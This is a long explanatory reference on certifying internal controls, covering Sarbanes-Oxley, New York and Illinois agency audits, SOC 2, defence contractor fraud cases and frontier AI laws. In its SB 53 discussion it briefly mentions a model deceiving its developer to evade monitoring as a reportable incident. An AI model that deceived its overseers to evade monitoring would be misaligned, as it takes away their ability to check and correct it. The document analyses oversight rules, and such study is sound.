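Section 404(a) requires management to publish its own assessment of financial reporting controls each year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote the detailed rules. Management must use a recognised framework, usually COSO's. The SEC expects management to evaluate the design of the controls and test their operation, and requires it to keep evidence that reasonably supports its conclusion. This puts section 404(a) at level 3.

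For the smallest companies, level 3 can be fairly undemanding. In 2007 guidance, the SEC let managers adjust the amount of evidence to the risk. Where the risk is low, they can rely on self-assessments and routine monitoring, and in a small company their daily involvement with a control may be enough. A chief financial officer who reviews every payment learns a good deal about whether the reviews happen but is a poor judge of their quality.

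Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine the same controls and publish an opinion on them. The auditor follows the PCAOB's standard, so this is level 4 evidence. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies, generally those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. The SEC extended the exemption in 2020 to many companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Managers at exempt companies must still certify under section 302 and carry out their own assessment under section 404(a).

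Under section 906, an officer who certifies a financial report while knowing that it does not meet the act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful. But section 906 concerns the financial report, and a wrong opinion about controls is much harder to prosecute. In a 2015 study of companies that had to correct their published accounts, Rice, Weber and Wu found no evidence that companies were more likely to be penalised if they had failed to report weak controls. Lawsuits and management departures were more common at companies that had reported the weaknesses beforehand, perhaps because the warning made it harder for managers to plead ignorance. This pattern would give managers who knew about it some reason not to report weaknesses.

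### New York's cybersecurity certificate for financial companies

The New York State Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, has a yearly certification requirement in section 500.17(b) that is stricter than the state's rules for its own agencies.

By 15 April, a company must submit either a certification that it materially complied with the regulation in the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it didn't. The acknowledgment must identify the sections the company failed to meet and give a timetable for repairs. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign. Requiring both signatures probably helps, because the security chief works much more closely with the controls than the chief executive does and can't easily plead ignorance of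 them.

The department also requires a company to base its certification on data and documentation sufficient to determine accurately, and to demonstrate, that it complied. The company must keep those records for five years, including records of any systems that needed material improvement and what it did about them. The department can ask for the records to check the certification.

The regulation requires companies to conduct or commission penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the company's systems, at least once a year. The largest companies must also arrange independent audits of their cybersecurity programmes, which internal auditors may carry out if they are free from management's influence. The regulation does not prescribe sample sizes. The certificate belongs at level 3, because a company could hardly demonstrate a year's compliance without evidence that its controls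 operated during that year.

The department has fined companies whose certifications turned out to be wrong. In 2021 National Securities Corporation, a brokerage, agreed to pay $3 million after the department concluded that it had falsely certified compliance for 2019. The company had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 EyeMed Vision Care, a vision insurer, agreed to pay $4.5 million after the department found that its certifications had been improper and that it had lacked multi-factor authentication on an email account that an intruder entered.

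These settlements each covered several violations, so they do not show the penalty for a false certificate alone. In both cases the department found the problem while investigating a breach. Without a breach, a false certificate could perhaps go unnoticed for years.

### SOC 2 reports

Many companies store data or run software for other businesses, whose managers want to know that the supplier's controls work. Federal agencies need to know this too, because OMB holds them responsible for risks in the work they outsource. GAO lets them use the work of a supplier's auditors. Suppliers commonly provide a SOC 2 report, based on an examination that follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. No general law requires one, but customers often make it a condition of a contract, and suppliers typically renew it every year.

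The supplier's management asserts in writing that its controls meet the criteria, and an outside accounting firm gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months, and it lists the accountant's tests and any deviations.

In the leaver example, a Type 1 report could confirm that the supplier had a sensible process on 30 June for closing former employees' accounts, but it would not show whether anyone had followed it in May. The customer needs a Type 2 report to learn that.

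A Type 1 report is therefore level 2 evidence, even though an independent party wrote it, while a Type 2 report is level 4. A supplier that advertises only that it "has a SOC 2" has not told its customers which type it has. AI developers hold these reports too, so the question of which type applies to them as well.

The customer also needs to check the report's scope, because the supplier chooses which system it covers and whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy to the required security criteria. A strong Type 2 report on a billing system is no evidence about the servers where the same company stores its customers' documents.

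### The rules compared

The last column gives the lowest level of evidence that would satisfy each rule. An organisation can always do more, and some do.

| Rule | Who signs | Criteria | Must anyone test operation? | Records | Who checks | Cost of a false statement | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, Circular A-123 | Agency head | 17 principles, close to the Green Book's | Management judges; no method set | Enough to support the statement | Inspector general may audit | None in the circular | 2 |
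| New York agencies, B-350 | Agency head | Six legal duties; COSO for the controls | Form asks about tests and results | Written justification on the form | Budget division; comptroller may audit | None on the form | 1 |
| New York public authorities | Compliance officer at the MTA | Four sets of guidelines at the MTA | Assessment required; method open | None described in the MTA memo | Audit committee receives the MTA memo | None in the MTA memo | 1 |
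| Sarbanes-Oxley 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Controls over company reports | Evaluation required; method open | No list in the section | SEC | SEC action | 2 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 404(a) | Management | Recognised framework, usually COSO | Yes, by management | Evidence giving reasonable support | SEC | SEC action | 3 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 404(b) | Outside auditor | Same framework as management | Yes, by the auditor | Auditor's working papers | PCAOB inspects the auditor | Sanctions against the auditor | 4 |
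| 23 NYCRR 500.17(b) | Top executive and security chief | The cybersecurity regulation | Evidence must demonstrate a year's compliance | Five years | Department of Financial Services | Settlements in the millions, with other violations | 3 |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Management and outside accountant | Accounting institute's criteria | No | Accountant's working papers | Customers read the report | Depends on the contract | 2 |
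| SOC 2 Type 2 | Management and outside accountant | Accounting institute's criteria | Yes, by the accountant | Accountant's working papers | Customers read the report | Depends on the contract | 4 |

The severity of the penalty is only loosely related to the strength of the evidence required. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, officers can face prison over financial reports, yet section 302 lets them choose how to evaluate their controls. A supplier's customers can impose a lesser penalty, refusing to buy, but they can insist on a Type 2 report, for which an auditor tests the supplier's controls.

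### What outside testing changes

Level 4 evidence is only worth its extra cost if outside testers find weaknesses that management would have missed or kept quiet about. This is hard to study because the reports omit any weakness that nobody disclosed, so researchers have had to look for other signs of these weaknesses.

In a 2012 study in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Rice and Weber examined companies that had restated their published accounts to correct errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported those weaknesses when the errors were made, and the share fell over the years studied. The companies were reporting under section 404, so outside auditors had generally examined the same controls.

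Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed to raise outside capital, used a large audit firm or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report it if the auditor had put more effort into the audit. Rice and Weber concluded that incentives affect what both managers and auditors report. The finding about other services fits the advice to ask what else a tester does for the organisation, although the association can't prove that the fees caused weaknesses to go unreported.

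The sample makes examinations look worse than they are. If an auditor finds a weakness early and the company repairs it, the company may never have to restate anything, so that success doesn't appear in the data. Hindsight also makes weaknesses easier to see. Still, roughly two thirds of companies with serious control problems had reported nothing wrong, which is a poor result for a system with an outside check. This suggests that level 4 evidence is stronger than management's word but well short of proof.

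In a 2017 paper in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Ge, Koester and McVay studied small companies that were exempt from section 404(b)'s outside examination between 2007 and 2014. They estimated which of the companies reporting effective controls probably had weaknesses they hadn't disclosed, then compared the money the exemption saved with the cost of those weaknesses.

The exempt companies saved an estimated $388 million in audit fees over the period, but Ge, Koester and McVay estimated that companies that failed to repair their controls lost $719 million in future earnings. They also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect the undisclosed weaknesses, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. These two figures should not be added together, because lower earnings are a real loss to the company, whereas a delayed fall in the share price mainly harms people who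 bought before the fall and benefits those who sold to them.

On the earnings figure alone, the exemption cost nearly twice what it saved. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers had to infer which companies had hidden weaknesses, and companies with weak controls may earn less for other reasons, such as poor management. Audit fees also exclude the time company staff would have spent preparing for the auditor, so the true savings were probably larger.

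There is a reasonable case against requiring every company to have an outside examination. GAO's 2025 report on Sarbanes-Oxley found that larger companies pay more in total to comply, but smaller ones pay more relative to their size. In the year companies lost their exemption from the auditor's examination, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent. A company with billions in revenue would hardly notice this increase, but a small biotechnology company with no product on sale could have to employ one or two fewer scientists.

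Management's own assessment may also achieve part of the benefit for less money. In a 2011 study, Kinney and Shepardson compared small companies that had started auditor examinations with those that had started only management assessments. Reports of material weaknesses increased by broadly similar amounts in both groups. The researchers suggested that management reports, combined with an ordinary audit of the accounts, might be a cheaper way to get small companies to disclose their weaknesses.

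Kinney and Shepardson's findings only partly conflict with those of Ge, Koester and McVay. Kinney and Shepardson counted the weaknesses that companies disclosed, which showed that management assessments bring many problems into the open. Their count could not include weaknesses that managers missed or concealed, which an outside tester is meant to find.

The right amount of outside testing therefore depends on who is harmed when a control fails. If a small company's weak controls mostly cost its own shareholders money, the shareholders might reasonably decide that outside testing isn't worth $219,000 a year. The argument for an exemption is much weaker when a failure would mainly hurt people outside the company, because they bear the risk without getting any of the savings.

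## What government auditors found behind unsupported certifications

New York's state comptroller has repeatedly sent auditors to check what supported agencies' yearly certificates. Buyce, the audit director responsible for this work, says it began with a 2003 audit of the agencies' internal audit units, which led to the Internal Control Task Force. The office audited the quality of some certificates in 2008 and returned to the subject in 2012 with audits of 12 agencies.

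### New York's audits of 2012

The auditors checked whether each agency had filed its certificate by the 30 April deadline, answered the questions in enough detail and kept records to support its answers. They first looked at the 2011–12 certificates of all 61 agencies that had to file. They then visited 12 agencies, including the State Police and the Education Department, and compared each one's answers with its records (Garceau and Buyce, 2013).

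Of the 61 agencies, 32 filed on time, 21 filed late and eight still hadn't filed by the end of December. Buyce's later slides show that 2 per cent, or about one agency, had not filed, so most of the eight probably filed eventually. A late certificate is weak evidence about an agency's controls, but the delays suggest that agencies faced few consequences for missing the deadline.

Every agency that filed answered all the questions and rated its own compliance. On a first reading, at least nine gave too little detail, most often about training. One wrote that managers recommend refreshers "as situations and agency changes dictate". An auditor can't check that answer because it includes no course, date or number of employees.

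Seven of the 12 agencies the auditors visited had given too little detail, and many of the gaps concerned testing. Three agencies listed their high-risk activities without the results of the reviews. A fourth explained how it did its reviews but listed no activities or results. Two did not describe how they tested controls, and three did not explain how they made sure managers carried out repairs.

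The New York State Comptroller's *Quality of Internal Control Certifications (Follow-Up)* (2015) recounts that auditors concluded 10 of the 12 agencies needed to improve their certificates. One of the ten, the Office for the Prevention of Domestic Violence, was faulted only for one thin answer, so the finding does not mean that ten agencies signed false statements. The auditors chose the 12 as a cross-section, not at random, so the result cannot be projected onto the other 49 agencies.

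The audits were also limited in scope. In the report on the Department of State, the New York State Comptroller explains that the auditors did not assess the quality of the department's control system, nor did they intend to. An agency with no documents to support its certification may therefore still have had excellent controls. Garceau and Buyce add that the auditors weren't evaluating compliance with the Internal Control Act either, although at seven of the 12 agencies they came across problems that cast doubt on it.

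### Testing that agencies could not show

The state's housing agency, the Division of Housing and Community Renewal, is the clearest case. On 26 April 2011 it certified full compliance with every provision of the act, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Quality of Internal Control Certification* (2012), a title shared by every report in the series. Its certificate described programmes for testing compliance and systems for monitoring repairs, but the evidence auditors found did not show that either was in place.

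The auditors recommended that the agency make sure testing and monitoring systems "are in place", which suggests they thought the agency lacked these systems and had not simply lost the records of its tests. The agency had also failed to explain in its certificate how it monitored specific risks and corrective action plans, the same area where evidence was missing.

Someone who read only the certificate might have put the housing agency at evidence level 3, because the agency described its own testing. When the auditors visited, they found that the claim about testing was at level 1.

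A second agency, which Garceau and Buyce do not name, claimed full compliance with the duty to run a programme of internal control review. But its internal control officer had not yet read many of the managers' self-assessments, had verified none of them, and had not checked whether managers had carried out their corrective action plans.

Another unnamed agency had somewhat better evidence. Staff in its individual units had tested controls while assessing their risks, which might count as level 3 for those controls if they did it properly, but nobody at the centre tested the assessments. The agency kept a database of all audit and review findings but had no evidence that anyone followed them up. It had nevertheless reported that its system for testing, tracking and monitoring was fully compliant.

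The state parks office filed its certificate on 25 June 2012, 56 days late, and claimed full compliance. According to the New York State Comptroller, the office had not yet completed a programme of internal control review.

### Work that left no record

Some agencies may have done the work without keeping records of it. The parks office could not show that it had told all its staff who the internal control officer was, or that every employee had received appropriate training. Garceau and Buyce found agencies that described informal processes for review and follow-up but had no documents showing that either had taken place.

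The informal reviews may have been useful, but GAO's strictness about missing records makes sense for the evidence behind a certificate too.

The Department of Economic Development certified full compliance on 24 April 2012 without describing how it tested controls, how it monitored repairs or what its reviews of high-risk activities had found. But the New York State Comptroller reports that when auditors visited, the department produced sufficient records to support every statement it had made.

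This result does not show that the department tested its controls. Its internal control officer had each division head list the division's functions, main risks and matching controls, and rate each risk as high, medium or low. The officer criticised the answers and sent executives a list of the high-risk activities. This is a sensible way to decide what to test, but a department could document every step without testing any controls. The auditors were checking the department's statements, so a department that wrote nothing about testing did not have to show evidence of it.

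### Records that contradicted the certificate

One agency certified that it fully complied with the training duty, although its records showed that it had trained nobody in internal control since 2009–10. Garceau and Buyce do not name the agency, but the Department of State fits the description. All its employees had to complete an online module in 2009–10, and the department had organised no staff-wide training since.

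The department had written this in the certificate itself, so anyone who read the answer below the rating could have seen that the two did not match. The auditors still judged the certificate to be of the necessary quality, because the answers were complete and the records supported them. Garceau and Buyce counted three agencies that claimed full compliance on training but whose own descriptions indicated only partial compliance.

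The Department of Economic Development did much the same with internal audit. Professional standards require an outside assessment of internal audit units at least once every five years. The department reported that its unit had not had this assessment, but still rated its internal audit function fully compliant.

Officials who intended to deceive are unlikely to have put the contrary evidence on the same form. They may have considered the shortfall too small to matter, or treated "fully compliant" as the normal answer. Either way, the written explanation was more informative than the rating, and a budget examiner who only counted ratings would have missed the shortfall.

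### Testers who were not independent

At two of the 12 agencies, including the housing agency, the same person was both internal control officer and director of internal audit, and so was checking their own work. At a third agency, the audit director reported to the control officer instead of the head of the agency. That director could at least disagree with the control officer, but only by criticising a superior.

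Only seven of the 12 agencies had internal audit units. Three of those seven claimed that their units met professional standards, although the units had never had the required outside assessment. The auditors in those units may have been very good, but no outsider had ever checked how they worked, and their tests were the best evidence their agencies were likely to have.

### Clean results and the follow-up

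The New York State Comptroller made no recommendations to the Office of the Medicaid Inspector General, which investigates fraud in the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes, or to the Office of the Welfare Inspector General. The Medicaid office filed on the day of the deadline and claimed full compliance except for one provision that did not apply to it. The Comptroller found its answers complete and supported by records. Both offices investigate other people's claims, which may have made their staff more careful about keeping evidence for their own.

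The Office for the Prevention of Domestic Violence reported a mixture of compliance, partial compliance and noncompliance, and the New York State Comptroller found that the office's records generally supported its answers. An official comparing the ratings would have ranked this office below the housing agency, even though its certification was much more reliable.

An agency could admit a fault without admitting all of it. The Department of Agriculture and Markets filed more than four months late and reported only partial compliance on training, because it didn't train its line staff. The New York State Comptroller found that the department had no formal training programme for managers either.

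The auditors followed up two years later and examined the certificates for 2013–14. Of the 23 recommendations in the original reports, the agencies had implemented 19, partly implemented three and left one unimplemented. Seven of the ten agencies with recommendations had dealt with all of them. The housing agency, the parks office and the State Police had not finished.

An 83 per cent success rate is impressive for audits that carried no fines, and it suggests that many of the faults came from inattention. But the auditors again examined certificates rather than controls, so the improvement may have been partly in the paperwork. Buyce later described another series of audits, begun in 2015, that examined how agencies handled all five components of internal control. Its first two final reports, on the Workers' Compensation Board and the agency that runs the state's welfare programmes, were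 positive.

### The Federal Election Commission's assurance statement

The inspector general of the Federal Election Commission, which enforces the campaign finance laws, hired the accounting firm Brown & Company to examine the programme behind the commission's statement for fiscal year 2024. The firm issued an adverse opinion in *Examination of Federal Election Commission's Office of Management and Budget Circular A-123* (2026), concluding that the commission's internal control and risk management programmes were not designed and operating effectively on 30 September 2024.

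The commission's process closely resembled the one New York recommends. Every year, each of seven assessable units filled in a template with its control objectives, risks, controls, tests and results. The chief financial officer's staff compiled the answers into a summary, which managers used to support the statement of assurance.

Brown & Company found that four of the seven reviews did not meet federal requirements. Staff had listed broad categories, such as policies or reports, where the template called for a specific action by a named official. They had supplied supporting documents without matching them to particular controls, and they often hadn't recorded how frequently a control operated. In the leaver example, the tester would get a folder of staff policies and system logs without knowing which log showed account closures or whether the deadline was a day or a month, and so could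 not define a deviation or count how many had occurred.

The units rated their controls as meeting "All", "Most" or "Some" of the principles, but did not assess how likely each shortfall was to cause harm or how serious the harm might be. The commission also never evaluated whether the shortfalls, separately or together, amounted to a material weakness, and an agency that skips this evaluation can truthfully report that it found none.

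The firm also sampled 14 directives, policies and procedures and reported that seven did not reflect current law or practice. The commission expected to update its travel card policy at least once a year, but the version in use dated from 2015. Brown & Company considered its findings systemic and concluded that they affected the reliability of the information behind the statement of assurance.

Managers agreed that several policies needed updating. They also agreed to appoint a chief operating officer, as the law requires, once the commission again had enough members to take official decisions. It had two of its six commissioners when the report came out. But the managers rejected the most important criticisms, maintaining that their reviews suited a small agency and gave reasonable assurance, and that a separate fraud assessment was unnecessary because the risk of fraud was low. Brown &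 Company replied that the managers had not provided enough evidence for these claims and kept every finding.

The managers had a point about proportion, since a small agency can't document every control as thoroughly as a large department. But size does not explain why staff failed to match the documents they already had to the controls those documents were supposed to support. Elsewhere in its report, Brown & Company described the internal control programme as "partially effective". The firm worked mainly from documents and interviews, and its account of its methods does not describe testing a sample of individual controls in operation. It therefore showed that the commission could not support its conclusion, but not that payments went astray or computer systems failed.

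The opinion came 20 months after the date it covered. In the meantime, OMB had replaced the version of Circular A-123 that applied in 2024. Brown & Company checked that its recommendations fitted the new version, but acknowledged that the new text is less prescriptive about fraud. An agency with the same records might be judged slightly less strictly today.

### Illinois's technology department

*Certification by chief executive officers*, a section of Illinois's internal auditing law, requires each state agency head to certify by 1 May each year, based on an evaluation, whether the agency's controls fully comply. The certificate goes to the Illinois Auditor General, who must audit or examine every state agency at least once every two years.

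The Illinois Department of Innovation and Technology runs computer systems for many other state agencies, so weak controls there can affect much of the state government. The accounting firm Roth & Company examined the department for the Illinois Auditor General, covering the two years to June 2022. The Auditor General's *State Compliance Examination* includes a letter of assertion that the department's leaders signed for this examination, in addition to any yearly certificate.

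The leaders wrote on 6 March 2023 that the department had "established and maintained an effective system of internal controls" over compliance. The examiners identified 12 material weaknesses in those controls and 14 less serious deficiencies. They had discussed their findings with the department on 23 February, and its chief internal auditor had replied in writing on 28 February, so the leaders knew of the findings when they signed.

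In the letter, the leaders asserted that the department had complied with various laws "other than what has been previously disclosed and reported in the Schedule of Findings". They made no such exception when they asserted that its controls were effective. Under this reference's definition of a material weakness, the department could not properly claim effective controls with even one of the 12 weaknesses outstanding.

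The examiners tested the same kind of control as in the leaver example. Of 223 people who had left, two still had access to the department's network and remote access system. Four people, possibly including those two, kept access to the financial system for between three and 164 days after leaving. These are low rates, though 164 days is a long time for a former employee to have access to financial records. The department had no policy setting a deadline for closing leavers' accounts.

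The examiners could not test several other controls or calculate their failure rates because the department did not provide complete and accurate lists of the items to be tested. They had asked for lists of changes to staff access, new administrator accounts, software changes and security incidents, among other things. The leaver control has a failure count because it was one of the controls for which the department could produce such a list, so the count does not show that it was weaker than the untested controls.

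The department's own auditors completed only four of the eight audits planned for fiscal year 2021, and the department did not meet the legal requirement to review all its major control systems every two years. Management blamed a lack of resources. The post of chief internal auditor was also vacant from late September 2020 to mid-February 2021, which probably contributed.

Like New York's informal follow-up, other controls may have operated without leaving evidence. Officials were supposed to review the department's quarterly property reports before submission, but the department could not show that anyone had reviewed any of the 16 reports.

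Two of the letter's three signers, the acting secretary and the chief fiscal officer, took their senior posts after June 2022, so they had to rely on poor records for much of what they asserted about the earlier period. This is a common problem with yearly statements, because an official who arrives in January may have to sign for a predecessor's year.

The examiners did not give an overall opinion on the controls or try to find every weakness, so there may have been more than 12. Of their 26 findings, 23 repeated findings from the previous examination. Regular outside testing made the problems public but did not get the department to fix most of them.

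### Defence contractors and the move to outside assessment

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US Department of Defense have had to meet 110 security requirements since the end of 2017. Most relied mainly on their own checks of whether they did. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently put in place required protections such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. From late 2020, contractors generally had to assess themselves and submit a score to the government, ranging from −203 if they met none of the requirements to 110 if they met them all.

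MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, submitted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025, the Department of Justice announced that MORSECORP had agreed to pay $4.6 million and had accepted responsibility for these facts.

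Before July 2022, MORSECORP might have argued that it had misunderstood the requirements. That month, the consultant gave it a result that differed from its statement by 246 points, but the company did not correct the statement for 11 months.

In September 2025, Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which manages research contracts for the Georgia Institute of Technology, agreed to pay $875,000 to settle government allegations that it had submitted a score of 98 for a "fictitious" campus-wide computer environment that did not correspond to any system handling the defence information. The settlement did not establish that the allegations were true. If they were, the score covered the wrong system, and even a careful assessment of it would not have supported the statement.

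The Department of Justice brought both cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who makes false claims for payment. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Whistleblowers started both cases, and the one in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

The Department of Defense has since decided to rely less on contractors' own scores. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme began appearing in new contracts in November 2025. Contractors that hold only basic contract information still assess themselves every year. Many of those with more sensitive information will need an accredited outside firm to assess them every three years, and government assessors will examine those that handle the most sensitive work. Under the timetable published in 2025, outside assessments will generally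 be required in the relevant new contracts from 10 November 2026.

CMMC moves many contractors from level 1 or 3 towards level 4, but its outside assessments have limits. The contractor chooses and pays the assessing firm, although conflict-of-interest rules bar a firm from assessing a company it recently advised. The assessment mostly reflects the state of the controls at the time of the visit. In the years between visits, the government relies on a senior company official's signed affirmation that the company still complies, though signing exposes the official to legal risk under the False Claims Act.

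### What followed for the people who signed

The four main cases involved different faults, and they had very different consequences.

| Organisation | Fault behind the statement | Who exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York housing agency | No evidence that the testing it described was in place; control officer was also audit director | State comptroller's auditors | Recommendations, some still unfinished at the follow-up |
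| Federal Election Commission | Records too vague to support the ratings | Accounting firm hired by the inspector general | Adverse opinion and 11 recommendations, some disputed |
| Illinois technology department | Examiners' findings contradicted the claim of effective controls | Accounting firm working for the auditor general | Public findings, most of them repeats |
| MORSECORP | Consultant's score contradicted the company's own | Whistleblower and the Department of Justice | $4.6 million settlement |

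In New York, the head of an audited agency had 90 days to tell the governor, the comptroller and legislative leaders what the agency had done about the recommendations and to explain any it had not implemented. Officials at the Department of Economic Development agreed with the auditors and planned an outside assessment of their internal audit unit within a year. The comptroller's reports impose no penalty on the officials who signed, and neither do the reports on the Federal Election Commission and the Illinois department.

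A light response is defensible when the problem is a missing training record or an answer that lacks detail, and the New York follow-up shows that it can work. It is harder to defend in Illinois, where the department repeatedly accepted findings and then received the same ones again. An official there could reasonably conclude that an unsupported statement would lead only to another critical report two years later.

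The contractors faced a real financial cost, but it fell on the organisations rather than on individuals. The settlements also depended on insiders who knew the submitted score was wrong and had a legal route to report it. An employee in the security team may have written the document that contradicts a statement, but an outside auditor who visits every few years may never see it.

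## What AI developers must state about their safety controls, and to whom

Frontier developers must publish a safety framework, review it once a year and avoid making materially false statements about it. None of the main American and European rules for these developers requires an executive to sign a yearly statement that the company's safeguards work, though New York requires something close to that from bank chief executives for cybersecurity. Illinois will add a yearly outside audit from 2028, but lawyers describe its scope quite differently.

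### California's published framework

California passed the first of the state laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026. Most of the law's duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

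AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, lists ten topics that a framework must cover. They include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outsiders to assess whether the safeguards work. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company that rarely uses outside testers could probably comply by stating that. None of the topics sets a minimum standard for safeguards.

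The developer must also implement and comply with its framework, which turns its own promises into legal duties. How much this achieves depends on how specific the promises are. An investigator can test whether staff review every account flagged by the weapons filter within one day, just as they can test whether leavers' accounts are closed, but there is almost nothing to test in a promise of "appropriate safeguards". A cautious legal department therefore has some reason to prefer vague wording. Listed companies have less freedom to set their own standard, because they must assess their controls against a recognised framework written by someone else.

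When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Many of these assessments will be capability evaluations. The statute doesn't specifically require the results of safeguard tests, though a developer could include them among the other steps it took.

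The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Nobody has to sign the summary. The developer must keep whatever it redacts from its published documents for five years, but the statute sets no similar rule for the evidence behind those documents.

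The state may not hear about a failed safeguard either. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model counts only if it results in death, injury or one of the catastrophic harms that the law defines. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

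SB 53 therefore guarantees level 1 evidence. Earlier proposals in California would have gone further and required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how lawmakers rewrote it to bring it closer to California's law. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) treat the rewritten text as final in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

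The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* imposes most of the same duties as California's law, including the yearly review and the ban on false statements. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which may make it harder to comply by only promising appropriate safeguards. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act does not require audits.

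Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. It need not mention any safeguards, although it somewhat resembles the certificates that state agencies file. A developer that submits false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day until it corrects the error.

This could change, because the act will be administered by a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already runs the yearly cybersecurity certification for banks and insurers. The office may adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and the disclosure statement must contain any information it requires. It could perhaps use these powers to ask for a similar certificate about safeguards. The act itself suggests milder additions, such as sending the office a copy of the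 framework, and a developer might well challenge a rule that went much further. Until the office adopts such a rule, the RAISE Act guarantees level 1 evidence too.

### What the Illinois auditor has to examine

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The yearly filing that begins in 2027 is a separate disclosure statement about ownership and contacts. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the audit requirement in California or New York.

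Descriptions of the audit's scope vary. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests that auditors examine the models themselves. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) tells developers that auditors must evaluate whether internal controls are working. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says the audits assess compliance with the law as a whole, while DLA Piper (2026) says they assess compliance only with the section on safety frameworks.

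Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent audit of compliance "with the requirements of this Section". Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. The auditor doesn't have to examine incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections, and no clause requires the auditor to test a model.

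This is still a substantial audit if the auditor takes it seriously. Section 10 requires a developer to implement and comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to check what the developer did as well as whether the framework exists. If the framework promises that staff will review flagged accounts within a day, and they usually take a week, the developer has not complied. Section 10 also bans false statements, so a careful auditor would compare the developer's public claims about its safeguards with the evidence for them.

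The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it could receive a clean report.

The auditor must state whether the developer "has substantially complied" with section 10 and describe any "material deviations" from its requirements. A deviation here is a departure from the statute, which is broader than one failed item in a sample. The act defines neither phrase. Presumably, a developer could review one flagged account late and still substantially comply, but not if it switched off the weapons filter for three months. Each auditor will have to decide where to set the limit between those extremes, and two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same records.

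The report must also contain "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls. The idea that auditors must check whether controls are working probably comes from this requirement. But the act doesn't define internal controls or require a conclusion about their effectiveness. Its only example is whether the developer has made senior people responsible for implementation and given them enough power. An auditor could treat every safeguard in the framework as an internal control and test each one, or could simply describe the developer's management structure in detail.

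### Whether documents alone would be enough

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which gives a conscientious auditor good grounds for insisting on real tests. But the act doesn't name a particular standard, and financial auditing standards don't cover how to sample a misuse filter. It also doesn't specify whether the audit covers a whole year or conditions on a single day.

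The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. "Materials" can reasonably include system logs and test results. The clause doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to live systems, so an auditor who wants to send test requests to a safeguard might have to negotiate for that access.

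An auditor could therefore probably satisfy the clause by reviewing documents, as long as these included records of what people and systems actually did. For example, a log of when staff reviewed each flagged account is a document, and inspecting a random sample of its entries is a proper test of operation. An auditor who read only policies and committee minutes could describe the framework and the people in charge of it, but would have little basis for concluding that the developer had complied with it. The act sets no sample size that would show such an audit to be inadequate. On this reference's scale, the Illinois audit guarantees level 2 evidence, although a good auditor could produce level 4.

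The developer can make the audit harder to check by requiring the auditor to work on its premises or by restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. Such limits are reasonable because a precise account of how a filter fails would help anyone trying to get past it. But an auditor who can't keep notes can't meet GAO's standard for working papers, and a second auditor could not repeat the test on the same items.

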